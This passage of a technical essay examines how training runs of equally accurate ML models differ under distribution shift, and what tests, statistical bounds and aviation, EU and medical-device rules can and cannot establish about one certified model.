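Models with higher held-out accuracy sometimes have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten networks for Camelyon17, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the networks, longer training slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern vanished when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the longest-trained versions, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found some inverse relation in four of five other data sets.

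Averages can also hide such relations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on data from another hospital system. When shifted accuracy was measured on all 71,433 images, its correlation with held-out accuracy across the models was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. Because the overall trend is positive, accuracy on the remaining 23% of images must rise with held-out accuracy more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls.

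The researchers chose this subset using some models and confirmed the reversal on others, so it is not a chance result. But because they searched for images that would reverse the trend, its size does not show how often a hospital would encounter such a mix of patients. In a collection of photographs, drawings and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images.

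*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to produce a reversal. A model that memorises the wrong labels has to use those features, so its accuracy falls when they change.

The tests that researchers choose may also make the positive trend look more general than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a misleading feature, and prove that the trend disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they examined still showed the trend, so a good score on one of these is weak evidence that a model avoids relying on misleading features. It may still be good evidence that the model can handle milder changes, such as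 a new batch of similar photographs.

### Models of different and equal quality

The strong trends and the weak correlations between runs are compatible, because they come from different groups of models. Let h be a model's held-out accuracy and s its accuracy on a stress test, and suppose that

s = a + b × h + e,

where e is the part of the stress-test result that held-out accuracy does not explain. If h and e are unrelated, the squared correlation between h and s is

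b² × var(h) / (b² × var(h) + var(e)).

Suppose b = 1 and e has a standard deviation of one point. Across architectures whose held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points, the line explains 99% of the variation in s. Among runs of one pipeline, where that standard deviation is 0.1 points, it explains 1%. The line's typical error in predicting the stress-test result is one point in both groups, but it explains more of the variation in the first because held-out accuracy varies more there.

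In the ImageNet runs from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, the true spread between seeds was 0.034 points on familiar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. With b = 1, held-out accuracy could explain less than 2% of the variation on sketches, even if developers measured it perfectly. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which changing the starting weights or data order did not affect held-out accuracy but often changed accuracy on shifted data by at least ten points.

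The kind of shift also matters. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), models' ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy on close reproductions of the test, but about 0.6 with their accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images. However, these models differed in much more than their seeds.

Once researchers remove the effect of held-out accuracy, results on one shifted test may not predict results on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 2.7 billion to 32 billion weights on natural language inference. At several points during training, they tested each model on seven other data sets and subtracted the score expected from its held-out accuracy. They then correlated the remainders for each pair of data sets. The same pair could have a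 strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the pattern was no clearer in larger models. The individual correlations are uncertain because each model had only three runs and successive checkpoints resemble each other. But the raw scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one data set, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7%, roughly chance, on a third.

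### Choosing among candidate runs

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a training method for new domains incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the final model. Held-out accuracy is often a poor rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* concludes that held-out accuracy cannot justify choosing one model over another for shifted conditions without further assumptions. Developers can instead choose the run that does best on a stress test, because runs often differ under distribution shift.

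*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs ten times each. The pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation in how well the models generalised. If a developer picks a pretraining run because one fine-tuned copy generalised well, about three quarters of that copy's lead over the average should remain when the run is fine-tuned again. Held-out accuracy correlated only 0.51 with generalisation. If both are roughly normal, choosing by held-out accuracy would give about half the gain of choosing by measured generalisation.

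The ResNet-50 models' accuracy on pixelated photographs had a spread of 2.4 points, so the best of ten runs would be about 3.7 points above average. However, average accuracy was only 19.7%, so even the best model would misclassify about three quarters of the images.

Choosing the run that does best on one stress test may not improve results under other conditions. If results on two tests have correlation r, the expected gain on the second test is r times the gain from selecting on that test directly. With r = 0.1, choosing the best of ten runs on pixelated images would add only about 0.1 points on images with altered contrast. Finding one run that does well on every test takes many candidates. If five tests are unrelated, only one run in 32 is above the median on all of them.

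The choice of test can also lead developers to pick a worse model. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranks popular question-answering models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. It measures reliance as the drop in accuracy on questions that the shortcut cannot solve, then compares this ranking with rankings from shifted data sets.

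The rank correlation was above 0.8 for one shifted data set but only 0.09 for another, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary held-out test. Even on a data set with a correlation of 0.75, the model that scored highest relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best choice did. This is partly because shifted data sets can contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so models that use those shortcuts still score well. Štefánik and colleagues found that an informed choice of one data set can be better than an average over many.

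Small tests make selection less reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose corrected models by their average accuracy across groups on validation data. The chosen models did significantly worse on the final test, and validation sometimes favored the wrong settings. In all but one data set, the smallest groups had only two validation cases each. A model that guesses between two answers gets both cases right a quarter of the time, so with ten such models, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right.

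Developers therefore need to test the chosen model on data they did not use to choose it, and the kind of data depends on what they want to claim. New photographs from the same camera can show whether the model's lead was partly luck, but testing whether that lead extends to other cameras requires photographs from those cameras. With six cameras available, developers could choose the model using photographs from three and reserve the other three for the final test.

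*OOD-Chameleon* selects among training methods instead of finished runs. It uses a large collection of data sets with known shifts to learn which method suits which shift. The work is a proof of concept, and its recommendations may not extend to shifts unlike those in the collection.

### Reuse of a test suite

A fixed suite becomes less informative with repeated use. Each time developers keep a change because it raises the score, they fit the model more closely to the cases in the suite. Testing on new cases of the same kind corrects for this, but not for having trained the model on the tested condition. If developers add photographs without ink to the training data, good results on such photographs no longer suggest that the classifier ignores other irrelevant objects, such as a ruler beside the lesion.

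Researchers had tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, yet Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on the original tests still predicted accuracy on new reproductions of them almost perfectly. Scores were lower on the reproductions, partly because the new images were harder. Classifiers that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also did worse on its reproductions than on the original test. This evidence comes from models of very different quality and tests with thousands of images, so it offers less reassurance about a small stress suite that developers use repeatedly to choose among similar runs.

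### Generated and simulated conditions

Real data from a new condition can be scarce, so researchers also try to simulate it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generated chest X-rays that simulated a change of scanner or of the patient's recorded sex, and compared models' performance on these images with their performance on real shifted data. Results on the generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every combination of model and scanner shift, and for 83% of combinations when sex changed. For changes in sex, they also gave closer estimates of the size of the change in performance than conventional stress tests, which alter images in simpler ways. Size is harder to predict than direction, because if most shifts lower performance, always predicting a fall would get the direction right most of the time.

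Generated images can be unrealistically easy to classify. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on images from 13 versions of text-to-image models. Every classifier scored much higher on new images from its own generator than on real photographs, with the narrowest gap at 51.6% versus 30.5% and the widest at 99.2% versus 10.3%. The paper attributes this to generated categories being easier to tell apart. Because these classifiers were trained on generated images, the gaps do not measure how inaccurate a test made of generated images would be for a model trained on real ones. They are still a good reason to check such a test against some real cases before relying on a pass.

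For tabular data, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how features reach the model. A hospital might, for example, have older patients and record a blood test differently. The method applies both changes to labelled reference data and estimates the model's current performance from the result. In controlled experiments, representing the two changes separately and combining them generally improved the estimates. The method can only simulate changes that someone has observed.

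### Shifts nobody listed

Training on many known shortcuts may help with unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on examples with misleading features, keeping some types of feature out of training. As the number of types in training grew, both models became more accurate on the types they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a new shortcut from the unusual examples. A model can therefore score better on a suite of known shortcuts while getting worse on ordinary inputs, so developers also need to repeat the held-out test.

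These unseen types were still misleading features that researchers had identified and collected. No experiment of this kind can measure how a model handles a shift nobody has thought of. Shifts that harm only one model are also hard to anticipate, because they depend on its finished weights. A test suite written before training would include one only by luck, so developers would have to search for such shifts after training and repeat the search for every new run.

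## What test results establish about one certified model

Developers can't foresee every shift, but they can test the finished model directly. If it passes, they can put a statistical limit on how often it fails, provided several premises hold.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose developers fix a model's weights and run the model on n independent cases from its operating conditions, without a failure. The 95% upper limit on the model's true failure rate comes from the same formula as the earlier limit on failing runs, except that n counts test cases for one model:

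1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 cases and no failures, the limit is 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a great deal of testing. Aviation authorities commonly expect failures with "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A developer would need about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight, to show this by testing alone. This is one reason authorities also examine how developers specified, built and checked their software.

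| Premise | Example of a violation | Role of underspecification |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released model | Developers retrain after the test | Undermines the premise, because the new run can return a different model |
| Developers fixed the model before seeing the results | They test many runs and release one that passed | Adds to the risk, because held-out scores give little reason to prefer any one run |
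| The cases are independent | A hundred photographs come from one patient | None |
| The cases come from the operating conditions | The clinic buys a new camera | Makes a violation more dangerous, because passing the old tests does not determine behaviour on the new images |
| The test recognises every failure | Some reference answers are wrong | None |

Choosing among tested runs can invalidate the bound. If developers test 20 models whose true failure rates all equal 3/n, each has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

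The premise about operating conditions is the hardest to establish. Let α be the share of operating cases that belong to some kind absent from the tests. Without further assumptions, the limit on the failure rate becomes

(1 − α) × 3/n + α.

With 30,000 clean tests and α = 1%, the limit is about 1.01%, and almost all of it comes from the untested cases. Doubling the number of tests would lower the limit by only 0.005 percentage points.

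This worst case assumes that the model fails on every untested case. Engineers usually expect much better, because a model that has learned the task should cope with a slightly different camera. Underspecification weakens that expectation. A monitor can reduce α by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. EASA expects systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions for which the developer guarantees performance. If the monitor rejected nine tenths of the untested cases, α would fall to about 0.1%, but someone else would have to handle them.

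EASA also expects applicants to provide generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One classic bound is

√[ (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the flexibility of the model family, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With N = 1,000,000, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests bounds from a large test set as an alternative. The classic bound covers every model in the family, including all the siblings, but only on inputs from the training distribution. It therefore applies equally to the lesion classifier that relies on ink and the one that relies on the lesion.

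### The sibling objection

A certification engineer could object that the retraining experiments are irrelevant because only one model goes into service. The 3/n bound applies to that model's weights and does not depend on how developers obtained them.

Work on aviation standards gives this view some support. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or neither. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that, under the same draft, the engineers who implement a model on board receive a description of it that omits the learning rate and loss function. To implement the model, they need to know only what it computes.

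The objection is correct for direct tests. If the released copy of BERT scores 50% on sentences with the subject and object swapped, the scores of the other 99 copies do not change that result.

A safety case usually makes claims about conditions that developers did not test. For example, they might argue that a classifier with 96% accuracy on three cameras will work on a fourth. A sibling model that does equally well on the first three and fails on the fourth is a counterexample to that argument. It shows that the tests so far could not rule out the released model failing on the fourth camera, though not that it will fail. The developers then need to test the released model on that camera. Once they have done so adequately, the sibling's failure no longer matters for that camera.

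An assurance argument links evidence to a claim that a system is safe. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) separate confidence in the evidence from confidence in the reasoning that connects it to the claim. If sibling models disagree, the released model's test results still stand, but the reasoning from those results to untested conditions is weaker.

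Developers who have labelled photographs from the fourth camera, and know that the camera matters, should test the released model on them instead of testing its siblings. Siblings are more useful when labels are scarce, because developers can compare two models' outputs without knowing the right answers.

Suppose a hospital runs the released lesion classifier and one sibling on 5,000 unlabelled photographs from a new camera, and they disagree on 500. By the earlier bound on disagreement, the two models' error rates across all 5,000 must average at least 5%. The sibling could have made all the errors. A dermatologist can find out which model is wrong in each disagreement by labelling only the 500 disputed photographs, although this misses any errors the two models share.

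The number of siblings needed depends on how common the different behaviour is. If a fifth of runs behave differently on the new camera, the chance of including at least one such run is 67% with five siblings and about 96% with 14.

### A Bayesian example

Siblings also help developers estimate the prior probability that the released model is defective. Suppose 20% of a pipeline's runs have a hidden defect, such as reliance on ink marks, and the developers pick one run at random. If every run passes the held-out test, passing does not distinguish defective models from sound ones, so the chosen model still has a 20% chance of being defective, however many cases the test contains.

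Now suppose the developers add a stress test that catches 90% of defective models and never fails a sound one. Of 1,000 runs, 200 are defective and 20 of those pass, along with all 800 sound models. A model that passes is therefore defective with probability 20/820, or 2.4%. In general, if a share r of runs are defective and the test catches a share c of them, the probability after a pass is

r(1 − c) / [ r(1 − c) + 1 − r ].

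A held-out test can also help a little if the defect sometimes causes failures in it. Suppose the defect causes a failure in one of every 10,000 held-out cases, sound models never fail, and the developers reject any model with a failure. A test with 3,000 cases would then catch about 26% of defective models, and a pass would lower the probability that a model is defective from 20% to 15.6%.

A second stress test that independently catches 90% of defective models would lower the probability that the certified model is defective from 2.4% to 0.25%. If the second test catches only the same models as the first, the probability stays at 2.4%. The weak correlations between stress tests in the BERT experiments do not show which case applies, because tests can also be weakly correlated when they measure unrelated defects.

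The 20% is uncertain. If developers find the defect in two of ten sibling runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends from about 2.5% to 56%. If the released model then passes the stress test, the probability that it has the defect is 0.3% when calculated from the lower value and 11% when calculated from the upper one. A developer who trains only one model has to guess the starting probability.

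The calculation also depends on how often the test catches defects in the models that developers submit. If developers add cases similar to the test's to the training data, a model may learn to pass while keeping the defect. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50% and the share of defective runs, r, stayed at 20%, the probability that a passing model is defective would rise from 2.4% to 11%. If a structural failure affects every run, r is 100%, and even a model that passes is certain to be defective.

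Every aircraft or hospital that uses the certified model runs the same weights, so either all the copies have the defect or none do. The 2.4% is therefore not the share of copies in service that are defective. Installing more copies means that a defect would affect more places, but it does not make the risks independent.

### Evidence after retraining

If the developers correct a few labels and retrain the model, the old model's pass doesn't support the 2.4% figure for the new one, because the new weights come from a different run. Until someone tests the new model, its probability of having the defect is near 20%. Even that figure may be out of date, since changing the data can change the share of runs that acquire the defect.

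Evidence that does not depend on the weights still applies to a new model if the developers haven't changed what the evidence covers. This includes checks of the requirements, the data and the test equipment. Guarantees that hold for all weights also carry over, such as rotation invariance built into the architecture. So does the design evidence for a separate monitor that limits the model's outputs. An aerospace industry study, AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), concluded that simple monitors could maintain adequate safety if they detected and intercepted unacceptable behaviour quickly enough. Developers would still need to measure how often the monitor intervenes on the new model's outputs.

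Estimates of how much runs vary carry over to another run of the same pipeline, but not automatically to a run on changed data.

When a model's weights change, the developers have to repeat every measurement that depends on them, including held-out error, results for subgroups, calibration, stress tests and robustness proofs. The new model can have the same average score as the old one but fail on different cases. If the old and new versions of a yes-or-no classifier both have an error of 1% and disagree on 1% of cases, then in 0.5% of all cases the new version is wrong where the old one was right. Users may have learned to trust the system on those cases.

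There are two partial exceptions. If a reproducible build returns identical weights, all the evidence about the model still applies, as long as the hardware and software that run it also stay the same. Repeating only the last stage of training may preserve much of the old behaviour, as it did for refusals in Chang and colleagues' study. The old results would then help developers decide where to test first, but they would still need to repeat the tests.

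Test cases can also lose their value through reuse. EASA warns that another round of development may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

EASA's guidance on changes to approved systems is similar. If an applicant updates a model with a newer version of the training software, the objectives for training and verifying the model apply again, but the applicant can keep credit for collecting and labelling the data. If the applicant moves an unchanged model to new onboard hardware, the training objectives need no new work, but the implementation objectives apply. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that prior certification does not carry over automatically after such changes.

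### Aviation guidance

Aviation authorities have started with models that stop learning before they enter service. EASA does not currently accept models that learn in operation, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will also focus its first approvals on static models. This restriction helps ensure that the released model is the one that was tested.

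EASA's most detailed final guidance is still Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Several objectives in Issue 02 concern variation between training runs. Objective LM-07-SL calls for "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". The suggested approach is to choose a model family flexible enough to fit the task but not too variable, and to estimate that variation with methods such as resampling. Developers make these estimates on validation data. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNet-50 models would look highly reproducible on such data, even though their results on pixelated images varied.

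Under Objective LM-08, applicants should then confirm that the selected model's bias and variance are acceptable. EASA suggests measuring these with the mean and variance of the "in sample error", which it defines elsewhere as error on the training data. Flexible networks can fit their training data almost perfectly whatever the seed, so low variance on this measure would be very weak evidence that networks trained with different seeds behave alike on new inputs.

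Objective LM-11, which calls for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms", comes closest to requiring sibling runs. The accompanying guidance focuses on changes to the training data, such as replaced examples or labelling errors, and adds that random initialisation and other sources "may also be considered". Neither the objective nor the guidance sets a number of runs or a limit on disagreement, or requires comparing siblings on stress tests, so an applicant could probably comply by showing stable average accuracy.

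*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives an example of the kind of response an applicant might give, for a method that works out a system's operating conditions from data. The method involves no random training, so the paper treats instability from random initialisation as not applicable. The paper also shows that the method gives the same results for identical inputs, but acknowledges that this does not prove stability under label errors or distribution shift. It matches LM-11 to an objective called SU-LM-05 in Proposed Issue 03.

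Other EASA objectives require direct tests of the trained model. LM-12 covers its stability when inputs fluctuate across all intended operating conditions. LM-13 covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs outside the intended conditions, and deliberately difficult inputs. These tests show more about how the released model behaves than a seed comparison does. An applicant could combine them with LM-11 by running these tests on several siblings, then testing the released model more heavily wherever the siblings' results differ.

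Even thorough testing of the listed conditions leaves some combinations untested. EASA expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of parameters that describe the operating conditions. With ten parameters and four settings each, there are 720 pairs of settings but more than a million full combinations. A model could pass the tests for every pair and still fail when fog, low sun and a wet runway occur together.

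After verifying the trained model, developers convert it for the aircraft's hardware. EASA expects them to evaluate the converted model on the test data and check its stability and robustness. The 3/n bound should come from tests of the converted model, because conversion can change a model's outputs even without retraining.

### SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue is due to cover only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and it excludes the two most critical levels of aircraft software.

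According to the 2025 presentation, the draft treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This approach works well for conditions that the thresholds cover. If siblings that meet all the thresholds behave differently under other conditions, developers need to add a threshold or restrict the conditions of use. The presentation does not specify whether applicants must train siblings to look for such differences, and the draft's requirements may change before publication.

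A frozen model can give the same output every time for a given input, so EUROCAE's page can mislead when it also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The randomness in such a model comes mainly from its training, so showing that the installed software is deterministic does not address underspecification.

The FAA is also working through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's submission covered the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance for this low-risk function, in which the pilot always makes the decision. A more critical function would need stronger evidence about rare conditions, where sibling models are most likely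 to be informative.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This probably means that a system must maintain its performance, not that models from different training runs must make the same predictions. A lender could replace its model with an equally accurate one that rejects different applicants and still argue that accuracy had stayed consistent.

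Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act's documentation rules provide a stronger basis for measuring predictive multiplicity. Annex IV(3) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to describe "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" on whom the system is intended to be used. Article 13 requires providers to give similar information, where appropriate, to the organisations that use the system. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally accurate models make conflicting predictions for a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person. They recommend giving users a tool that measures this conflict for each new case.

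This is a reasonable way to supply the information, but the Act does not clearly require it. Both provisions also mention groups of persons, so a provider could probably comply by reporting accuracy for each age group, without training a second model. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed tool goes beyond the current obligations of organisations that use AI systems.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, whose development has run late. The European Commission's request for these standards defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, not the statistical accuracy of its predictions. That definition would allow the standards bodies to include stress tests or comparisons between runs.

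The Act applies to aviation through sector-specific rules. In November 2025, EASA responded to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assistance and teamwork between people and AI, and includes guidance on AI assurance. The specifications could eventually give the concept paper's approach more legal weight.

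Retraining can also trigger a new assessment under Article 43(4) of the Act, which requires one after a substantial modification. The article exempts changes to a system that continues to learn in service if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A planned change can still produce a model with a different weakness, so the tests in the plan matter more than whether the change legally counts as substantial.

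### Road vehicles, functional safety and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and supplements the standards on functional safety. For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how developers can use AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have also worked on a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

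AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, guides developers through an assurance argument for a machine-learning component. Burton and Herd explain that it covers each stage of development in turn and places the safety claims in the context of the wider system. Its verification stage calls for evidence about the trained model from data that the model's developers did not use.

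Sibling runs can be useful in assurance arguments of this kind. Burton and Herd call the remaining doubts in an argument assurance deficits, which developers should identify and show to be too small to cause concern. If siblings that pass the same tests react differently to fog, the developers can record that as a deficit and test the released model in fog. If they cannot test it adequately, they can restrict its use or add a monitor. A more precise average over the siblings would not remove the deficit.

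In the United States, manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices can get planned changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their effects. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can release a retrained model without a new submission.

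The safety of this arrangement depends heavily on the tests that each new model must pass. Suppose again that 20% of runs have a hidden defect, and that a manufacturer independently retrains and releases five models. If the only required test is a held-out test that every run passes, the chance that at least one release has the defect is 67%. With the stress test from the earlier example, that chance falls to about 12%.
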